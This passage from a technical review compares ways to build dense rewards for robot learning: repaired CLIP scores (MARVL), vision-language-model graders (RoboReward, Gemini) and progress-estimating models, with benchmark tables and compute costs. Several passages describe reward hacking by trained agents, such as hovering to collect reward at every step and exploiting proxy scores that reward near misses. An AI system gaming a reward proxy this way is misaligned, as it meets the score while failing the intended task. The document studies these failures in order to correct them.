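MARVL splits the change in the embedding since the first frame into a part that points from the start picture towards the goal picture and a part at right angles to it. It then multiplies the second part by $1-\alpha$, much as goal-baseline regularisation does with two sentences. In an earlier example, an arm moved closer to the handle, but its shadow lowered the score from 0.250 to 0.247. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the shadow's effect on the embedding shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, and the score becomes

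$$\frac{0.255}{\sqrt{1 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.2547$$

so it now rises with progress. The projection can also remove something useful, because reaching for a handle may change the picture in a different direction from opening the drawer. MARVL therefore divides a task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal picture, and moves to the next stage when the current picture is similar enough to the stage's goal.

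MARVL then passes the score through a soft threshold, set from the scores of frames in the first 10,000 steps. Nearly all of those frames are failures, so this threshold limits false rewards, whereas BiMI's limits missed rewards. In the invented drawer example, a threshold that only 1% of early frames pass would be about 0.263, and only 37% of frames with an open drawer would pass it. When the scores overlap that much, no threshold can keep both false and missed rewards low. An agent may also later find failures that score higher than anything in its first 10,000 steps.

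On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL learned faster than FuRL and succeeded more often. It matched the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed it on pushing an object and opening a door. Removing the projection or the stages slowed learning but did not lower the final success rate. Without the threshold, training on the button task collapsed. The stages and the projection seem to help an agent succeed sooner, and the threshold seems to help keep a working policy from getting worse.

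Zhou and colleagues introduce the score as an addition to the sparse task reward. If their agents kept receiving that reward, the results don't show that the repaired score can define the task by itself. The method also needs goal pictures. In the main experiments these came from the simulator, but a language model and an image editor could also produce them from the instruction. Agents given generated pictures did at least as well, although their training was less steady.

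### Asking a generative model to grade the robot

A more drastic repair is to replace CLIP. A generative vision-language model can take several frames and a question together and describe what happened before judging it. Luu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyse short segments of behaviour and then rate them, for example as bad, average or good. A small reward network learned to predict the ratings and supplied the reward during training.

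On six of seven groups of simulated tasks, this method did better than the CLIP score, *RoboCLIP* and a method based on pairwise comparisons. On the seventh, opening a drawer, it was about level with pairwise comparisons. When two pieces of behaviour are equally bad, a model asked to compare them may still pick one as better. Ratings avoid this problem. For opening a drawer, three rating levels worked best, and four did worse, probably because the model assigned them inconsistently.

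Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 50 demonstrations per task. The arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts when trained with the learned reward, 37% with a sparse reward and 23% when trained only to imitate the demonstrations.

*RoboReward* tests how accurate such judgements are. Its benchmark contains 2,831 videos of real robots, with human-checked grades from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's error is the average distance between its grades and the correct ones. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

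| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained on graded robot videos | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B was trained | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the worst of 22 | 1.61 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably more accurate. Errors also differ widely between settings, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of robot videos and 1.37 on another.

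The researchers then used the grades to train a real robot arm, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded, and tested each resulting policy in 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey placed on a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the maximum score for holding the monkey above the towel. An agent that already has the maximum score gains no reward by letting go, so this error may well explain why training barely helped.

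The most informative experiment in *RoboReward* varied the training data. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures from them by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the task was done. Their smaller model's error was 0.85 when it trained on both kinds of failure, 1.08 with only the false instructions, and 1.45 with neither. Like CLIP, a generative model grades failures poorly if it has learned mainly from successes.

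It may also give different rewards for two descriptions of the same task, an instability that *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates.

### What the judgements cost

A training run does not need a generative model to judge every frame. The table uses the speeds from *Reward-Zero*, which are 5 milliseconds per CLIP score and 2 seconds per caption.

| Method | Judgements for a million steps | Time |
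|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for every frame | 1,000,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Generative model for every frame | 1,000,000 | 23 days |
| Generative model once per 70-step episode | about 14,300 | 7.9 hours |
| 10,000 ratings that train a small reward network | 10,000 | 5.6 hours |

Episodes on the real arm lasted at most 70 steps, and Luu and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for each Meta-World task. Judging a video takes longer than captioning one frame, so the last two times are probably too low, and the reward network adds some computation. Even so, the difference from CLIP shrinks from a factor of 400 to roughly 4 to 6.

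Repairing CLIP takes comparatively little compute. MARVL needs about two hours of fine-tuning, done once. A million training steps then take about an hour per task on a single graphics card, including the time to compute the reward.

### Models that learn progress directly

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures of a single moment contain enough information for a dense reward. It used DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, and kept the encoder's output for every patch of the picture, because compressing the picture into one embedding can lose information about position. A small network combined the patch outputs from two camera views with a description of the goal, and learned to rank states as the hand-written reward does in 23 Meta-World tasks and a cube-picking task.

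On new episodes of these tasks, the model ranked pairs of states correctly more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. With its output as potential-based shaping and a reward for success, agents learned to solve tasks that they did not learn from the success reward alone. Images of a single moment can therefore be enough to track progress on tasks like opening a drawer. When a CLIP score fails to track progress with the drawer in plain view, the problem is more likely to be in the embedding or the comparison.

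The model had seen drawers opening but not closing in training, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 51% when Krack and colleagues tested it on closing one. They attribute this to the hand-written reward for closing a drawer, which is mostly zero until the task is done, whereas the model's reward rises gradually. On expert runs, the model's ranking agreed considerably better with the true ranking. Training such a model also requires hand-written rewards, so it can only extend existing rewards to new pictures and, perhaps, to similar tasks.

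A single moment is often not enough to judge a longer task. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied one task in which a robot turns over parcels and another in which it scans medicine bottles and puts them away. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. Their model learned to estimate how much of the task was complete, with lower values during mistakes such as dropping an object.

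On the parcel task, a version given four frames from the last tenth of a second had an average error of 1.49 percentage points. Spreading the four frames over three seconds reduced the error to 1.14, and a memory that the model updates at every frame reduced it to 1.10. The improvement from a longer history supports the argument that the current picture lacks some information about progress, although all three errors are small.

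Some pictures fit two stages of a task equally well. If a model assigns almost equal probability to 20% and 80% complete, a slight change in the picture can move its median estimate from one to the other. Wang and colleagues instead choose the likely value closest to the previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, this reduced the error from 6.0 to 3.3 points. They did not train a policy on these estimates, so the low errors do not show whether the estimates would stay accurate for an agent trained to raise them.

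### Which failures belong to CLIP

CLIP's confusion of spatial arrangements comes from its training data, since training with the same loss on different captions removed it. Its sensitivity to the camera also seems to be a fault of the particular encoder, because 500 pictures were enough to reduce it. The loss of fine detail about position has more to do with CLIP's design, in which one embedding summarises the whole picture. FuRL's results suggest that some of that detail survives, but patch features from an encoder such as DINOv3 provide it more directly.

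A single image of a shut drawer does not show whether there is a cup inside, so the remedy is memory or video rather than a better encoder. An agent may also hover to collect a reward at every step. Neither the encoder nor the use of single images causes this, since letting the agent earn the reward only once removes the incentive without changing the encoder.

Any learned proxy can give a high score to a near miss. Every model here is most reliable on the kinds of failure in its training data, and an agent in training will produce others. Captions for random arrangements, false instructions and shortened videos all widen the range of failures in that data, but the designer chooses them before the agent starts to learn. FuRL keeps correcting its score on the agent's latest failures, which requires the true success signal that a CLIP reward was meant to replace.
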